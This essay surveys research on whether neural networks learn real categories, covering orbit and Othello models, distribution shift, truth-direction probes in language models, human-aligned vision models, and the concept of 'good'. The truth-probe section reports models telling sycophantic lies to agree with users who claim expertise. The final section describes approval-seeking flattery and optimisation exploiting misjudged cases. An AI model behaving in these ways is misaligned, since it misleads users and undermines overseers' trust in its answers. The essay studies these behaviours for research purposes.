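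Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. They trained several networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, and almost all the predicted moves were legal. When they then trained the networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. That grouping is just what the training task required, but it is coarser than the real state of the game. The networks had still learned a good deal about the board. After further training, one of them, a transformer, correctly judged which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer that had never learned to predict moves.

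### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. A network that can't measure distances accurately can't calculate a force that depends on them. They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

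These networks predicted orbits well, but what they represented depended on how many past positions they could use. Liu and colleagues tried to read various quantities off each network's internal numbers with a linear formula, and measured the fit by *R*²:

| Positions available | Force | Size and shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A little algebra shows why. For a short time step Δ*t*,

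next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + *a* · Δ*t*²,

where *a* is the acceleration that gravity causes. A network that knows only the last two positions must work out *a*, or something equivalent, to predict the next one. A network with a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler did before Newton explained why planets move in ellipses.

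The networks that used long histories also predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points makes each point's error matter less. So anyone who chose among these networks by accuracy would have picked one that represented ellipses well and forces only roughly.

Liu and colleagues show that a general-purpose network can learn to represent gravitational force, but not that it discovers Newton's law. Every star in their simulations had the same mass, so the networks could not learn how force depends on mass. Researchers also need to know what quantity to look for before they can read it off a network, and finding it doesn't show that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues also chose the window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two.

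An orbit's ellipse is a real pattern by Dennett's test, since it summarises a long list of positions in a few numbers. It is also close to being a natural latent, because any long enough stretch of the orbit is enough to work out its size and shape. A learner could therefore find a category that exists in the world and that other learners would share, but still miss the law that produces it.

A network can predict orbits by fitting ellipses, so its success is weak evidence that it has found the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues needed a second task to find out what their network had missed. Sorting photographs of cats and dogs correctly is likewise weak evidence that a classifier has found a real division between them, but in that case we have no formula to compare its answers with.

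## What each position implies when the data change

A planet's orbit stays close to an ellipse until something disturbs it, such as a passing star. A network that had only learned to continue ellipses would then fail, while one that had learned the law of gravity might still predict the planet's path. A change in the data can therefore show what a model has learned, but we first need to know what has changed.

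### Three kinds of change

If *X* is an input and *Y* is its category, the probability of finding them together is

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) · P(*Y* | *X*).

Either factor can change, and people can also replace *Y* with something else.

- **The inputs change.** P(*X*) is different but P(*Y* | *X*) is not. When dark peppered moths became common, a naturalist who knew both forms could go on identifying them as before. A network that had learned the right probabilities for every possible input would also be unaffected, but real networks learn only from the inputs they get.
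- **The link between features and category changes.** P(*Y* | *X*) is different. If huskies start to appear in snow as often as wolves do, snow no longer helps to tell them apart.
- **The purpose changes.** People want a different *Y*. When a shopper's budget falls from $100 to $80, some shoes leave the category "footwear I can afford", although neither the shoes nor their prices have changed.

A model that learns only from labels can't distinguish a change in the signs of a category from a change in the purpose of its label, because in both cases familiar inputs come with unfamiliar labels. The distinction matters to the philosophical debate because realists think a category can stay the same while its signs change, whereas conventionalists think a change in how people apply a label may be a change in the category itself.

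### Two cues to a species

Suppose a network has to tell sheep from goats, which are equally common in its training photographs. The animal's shape indicates the right species 90% of the time. The background, a meadow or a rocky slope, does so 95% of the time. The two cues go wrong independently of each other. In 1,000 photographs we would expect these numbers:

| | In training | After the background stops helping |
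|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 855 | 450 |
| Only shape right | 45 | 450 |
| Only background right | 95 | 50 |
| Both cues wrong | 5 | 50 |

When shape and background disagree in the training photographs, the background is right in 95 of 140 cases, so the best rule is to follow it. This rule scores 95%, no better than using the background alone, so shape should affect the network's confidence but never its answer.

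If farmers move their animals around until the background no longer predicts the species, the same rule scores 50%, no better than guessing, while a network that used only shape would still score 90%. More photographs from the original farms would not have prevented the failure, because following the background was the best rule on those farms.

The farmers changed the link between background and species. An editor could change the inputs instead by selecting, without knowing the species, only photographs in which background and shape point to different species. The background would then be right 68% of the time and shape 32%. The network's score would drop by 27 points, even though the network would still be using the best rule. A falling score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the wrong category.

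Adding a third cue makes the network much more robust to changes in the data. Suppose the animal's coat is also right 90% of the time, independently of the other two cues. Any two cues now outweigh the third, so the best rule is a majority vote, which scores 98% in training and still scores 90% when the background becomes useless. Categories whose members share many properties have a practical advantage here, because a network can lose one property and still recognise the members. The advantage shrinks if the cues fail together, as they would in fog that hid both shape and coat.

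Researchers test real networks with pictures whose cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) describes the usual measure, shape bias, which is the share of answers that match the shape among those that match either the shape or the texture. People score 0.96. Because the measure ignores all other answers, a network can score well by getting a few pictures right and answering nonsense for the rest. Some models also now outperform people on certain kinds of degraded image, so relying on the same cues as people isn't always safest.

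### What the positions predict

Realists who explain kinds by mechanisms accept that a real kind can break down. If breeders crossed tigers with lions for many generations, the tiger's cluster of properties would lose the mechanism that holds it together, and even a network that had found the real kind would start to make errors. Gold is a more stable kind, because the effects of having 79 protons will stay the same.

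Conventionalists expect trouble when purposes diverge, as with the shopper's budget. Pluralists expect it when a new task depends on a different way of sorting the same things. For example, a network that sorts animals by descent will do badly at predicting how much mercury they contain, and more photographs of mammals won't help, because the task requires the category "predator".

The categories of special sciences should fail outside the scale or institutions they depend on. Gresham's law, for example, will fail if a government stops requiring sellers to accept good and bad money at the same value. The concept of temperature similarly stops being useful for a handful of molecules.

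A variable is a natural latent only while its two conditions hold. The coin with two possible biases met them almost perfectly with 30 flips in each half. Suppose that, one time in ten, someone secretly replaces the coin between the halves with a new one, which is equally likely to have either bias. Anyone who infers the first coin's bias from the second half will then be wrong about 5% of the time. The remaining uncertainty about that bias rises from 0.0005 bits to 0.29 bits, although neither coin behaves unusually.

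If different learners converge on the same concepts but those concepts don't track real kinds, their agreement on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that they will agree on unusual ones, and someone who searches hard for inputs on which they disagree should find some.

| Position | The category should work while | What would count against the position |
|---|---|---|
| Realism about mechanisms | the mechanism behind the cluster operates | clusters often break up while their mechanisms are intact |
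| Conventionalism | its users keep their purposes | learners with unrelated purposes keep arriving at the same groups |
| Pluralism | the task depends on the properties that the scheme tracks | a single scheme serves every task as well as its rivals do |
| Autonomy of the special sciences | scale and institutions stay the same | generalisations hold for one physical form of a kind but not for others |
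| Natural abstraction hypothesis | both conditions for a natural latent hold | capable learners do without the latent although both conditions hold |
| Convergent abstraction hypothesis | inputs resemble those the learners had in common | a determined search finds nothing that divides the learners |

Every position allows for some failures, so a failure alone refutes none of them. What repairs the failure is more informative. If new labels for the old representation are enough, the network already contained the information but used it wrongly. If only new training works, the network probably never represented the category that the new task needs.

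### Searching for pictures that divide the classifiers

The last prediction in the table is the easiest to test. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to an image. For each pair of classifiers, a search program adjusted the settings of an image generator until the two gave the same picture different labels, such as "lion" and "container ship". This produced 1,008 pictures from eight categories. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

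Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' scores are near 50% partly because of this design. The two classifiers each picture was made for always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them matches the person's answer, and the average over all four classifiers has to be about 50%. No classifier did much better than the rest, although the design allowed it.

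A more informative test used 17 robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The classifiers' agreement with people is well above chance, so they share part of the human boundary, but they differ from people more than people differ from one another.

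The convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts this pattern. "Lion" could still be a natural kind, because nature contains nothing halfway between a lion and a container ship, and a realist can say that the kind leaves such cases open. But people agreed about most of the pictures. Their agreement on cases that nature leaves open probably comes from a shared way of seeing, as Rosenberg suspected of agreement about species.

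### Truth in other words

"True" is a useful category for testing language models because a sentence's wording can change a lot without affecting whether it is true. Researchers give a model true and false statements, record its internal numbers, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the true statements from the false ones. Many of these probes use a single direction in the space of those numbers, called a truth direction. The usual score is the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

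Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements from four collections by adding typos and stray punctuation, reversing the word order as Yoda does in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, one 8-billion-parameter model's scores started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the wording became less like ordinary text. The same happened across models and collections. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly.

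Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the failure means the information itself had become harder to find, not just that an old probe no longer fit. Some of this may be because the altered text was harder to read, since people also misjudge garbled sentences, but that doesn't explain why translation hurt performance more than its effect on the text's predictability would suggest.

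Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto tested more natural changes and reached a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). They had another language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet English. For each of four models, they trained probes on the textbook prose and applied them unchanged to the other three styles. The average score on textbook prose was 0.775.

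| Change | Average fall in score |
|---|---|
| Different medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Different writing style | 0.10 |
| Different exam collection (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Different exam collection (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues seem generous in calling the truth direction largely robust to style. The probe starts at 0.775, only 0.275 above chance, and a change of style removes about a third of that margin. Training on all four styles recovered much of the loss, as one would expect if the original probe had relied partly on features of textbook prose. The largest fall is the most puzzling, because rewriting the MedMCQA questions in the style of the original exam made no difference. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how its examiners wrote the wrong answers. If so, the probe had partly learned what a typical wrong answer looks like in one exam.

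Negation gives an even clearer example of a misleading cue. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." In a 32-layer model, the probes were almost perfect from the fourth layer on. But on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. They would do this if they detected whether a city and a country belong together, a cue that matches truth in the simple sentences but is reversed by "not". In the middle layers, probes trained on the same simple sentences also handled negation well.

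This can be consistent with Haller and colleagues' finding that negation did not harm one of their probes, because they trained new probes on the negated sentences, while Poulis and colleagues reused the old ones. A model can still separate true from false negated sentences even if the direction that separates them has changed.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the mixed results. Using a 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. A probe trained on all five kinds and these lies together did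 well on every one. So a general direction exists, but training on narrower data doesn't reveal it, much as the network could classify photographs from the original farms without relying on shape.

Ying and colleagues also found directions that work for only one kind of truth, and others that work for several kinds but not all. This fits a pluralist account of the model's categories better than the idea of a single category "true". The model may not use the general direction at all. When they pushed a smaller model along the specialised directions, it favoured correct factual answers slightly more on average, but when they pushed it along the general direction, it favoured them slightly less.

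The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot also changed how the model represented truth. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before this training and 0.62 after it. The representation changed with the new purpose developers gave the model, although the facts stayed the same. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) similarly argues that models store many facts separately for different task formats.

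Models may also have a category and fail to use it. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording questions hardly changes a model's average accuracy but changes many of its individual answers. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tests small models on household tasks in a simulated world. The models did worse when instructions used unfamiliar names for objects. But when they had to match 111 such names to a list of 82 objects and places, they made too few persistent mistakes to explain the drop. They could mostly match the names to the right objects but didn't do so while searching a room.

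### Vision models trained on human judgements

If human categories follow stable clusters, bringing a model closer to human judgements should help it cope with new data. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). They used 4.7 million judgements in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out, and adjusted a large vision model until its similarity scores for the objects predicted these choices. They then used this "teacher" model to label the odd one out in ten million sets of three photographs, and trained other vision models on those labels.

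Before this training, one model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them with other animals. The models improved most when the three pictures came from very different categories. Their agreement with the majority human choice rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. Guessing would give 33%.

The models also performed better on new data. When they had only one labelled example of each category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. All the models improved on tests where the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of a category, such as different breeds of dog. They also improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on natural photographs that models tend to get wrong.

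These are real gains, but realists and conventionalists would both expect them. People chose the categories in the tests, so a model that sorts more as people do has an advantage whether or not those categories match divisions in nature. A better test would use a property that nobody had sorted by, such as which animals can catch the same disease. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that similarity depends on context and may vary between cultures, and that a perfect copy of human judgement would include its flaws.

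Training on human judgements also makes models more like one another. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares nine models trained this way with their original versions. After the training, the representations of eight of them were more similar to those of other models. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) also finds that fitting different models to the same human choices makes the geometry of their representations more alike. Some of the agreement between models could therefore come from human judgements they have learned from.

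What a model is trained to do also matters. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), a network trained to sort pictures into only eight broad classes matched human similarity judgements better than any of the ready-made models in the comparison. Networks trained on 1,000 categories did substantially worse, so learning finer distinctions doesn't necessarily bring a model's judgements closer to people's.

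Other studies found that accuracy and human-likeness can conflict. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), increasing model size and training time improved classification but reduced agreement with people about how different a distorted picture looks from the original. This doesn't contradict Muttenthaler and colleagues, who asked people about kinds of object, not blur or noise. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) reports that training one older type of network to attend to the same parts of a picture as people lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 80.3% to 68.7%. But the training also made its attention less like people's, so the experiment doesn't show how successful alignment would have affected accuracy.

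The results also depend on how severely the inputs are distorted. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) measures the severity of a distortion by how much it lowers people's accuracy. Vision transformers made more humanlike errors than convolutional networks did under mild distortions, but the order was reversed under severe ones, so testing only mild distortions would have led to the wrong conclusion about severe ones.

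### Would other minds share our concept of good?

"Good" is harder to study than "sheep" or "true", because people disagree about what is good and no measurement settles the matter. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses it to show why the difference between natural and merely convergent concepts matters. Some people think that Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, learned a fairly general concept of good. If the concept is natural, other capable learners should learn it too, and it should still apply in new situations. If it is only convergent, it may match ours in almost every case anyone has checked but differ elsewhere. The post leaves open which is true.

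The best argument that the concept of "good" is widely shared is that a learner needs some concept of it to predict people. People praise, blame, trust and punish one another partly according to what they think is good. A learner could pick up the concept from any large enough group, much as an alien could learn a city's laws. One commenter on the post doubts that "good" is a natural abstraction but allows that it might be one for a learner trying to predict humans.

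This argument concerns only what people *call* good, and applies only to learners that study people. An argument from evolution might apply more widely. Another commenter says human morality is an adaptation to living and cooperating in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, aliens that faced the same problem might have arrived at similar ideas, but intelligent insects living in colonies of close relatives might not have. This explanation therefore supports convergence only among minds that share a similar way of life.

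A third commenter objects that this confuses instincts with concepts. People are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic, yet they understand both ideas, so the insects could understand our concept of good without sharing our feelings about it. The objection is sound, but it makes a shared concept less reassuring, because a mind that knows exactly what we call good may not care about it.

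Ying and colleagues' language-model probes, which were trained on factual statements, also separated acts that people generally regard as ethical, such as telling a jury the truth, from unethical ones. This could mean that the model connects truth with goodness. But the same probes classified "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, so they may only detect whether a sentence fits what the relevant texts would lead a reader to expect.

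All three kinds of change can affect the concept "good". The inputs change when people face new choices, such as whether to edit an embryo's genes. The link changes when a familiar sign of goodness stops being reliable. If people reward a model for answers they approve of, approval is like the meadow in the sheep example. It usually accompanies helpful answers, but flattery can earn it without helping anyone. The purpose changes if people first want a model to predict what they approve of today, and later want it to work out what they would approve of if they knew more.

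Strong optimisation is a further danger. Suppose a model's judgements of possible acts match ours in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. Someone who checks 300 ordinary acts has a 97% chance of finding no mistake. But a program that searches a million acts for the one with the highest score will come across about 100 mistakes, and if the model overrates one of them enough, the program will choose it. The rate of agreement on ordinary acts is therefore a poor guide to what such a search will find.

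Pluralists would add that "good" may not be a single category. An act can be fair but harmful, or kind but dishonest. Two minds might share the categories "fair", "kind" and "honest" but weigh them differently, just as two networks might do with descent and habitat. The two minds would then agree about most everyday acts, which have all of these qualities or none, and disagree when the qualities conflict.

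Researchers could look for such disagreements by adapting Reznik and colleagues' method. They would train models on texts from different societies, search for acts that the models judge in opposite ways, and ask people from each society about those acts. Finding few such acts, or only acts that also divide people within each society, would be evidence of a concept shared across human cultures, but it would be little evidence about minds that had learned nothing from people.
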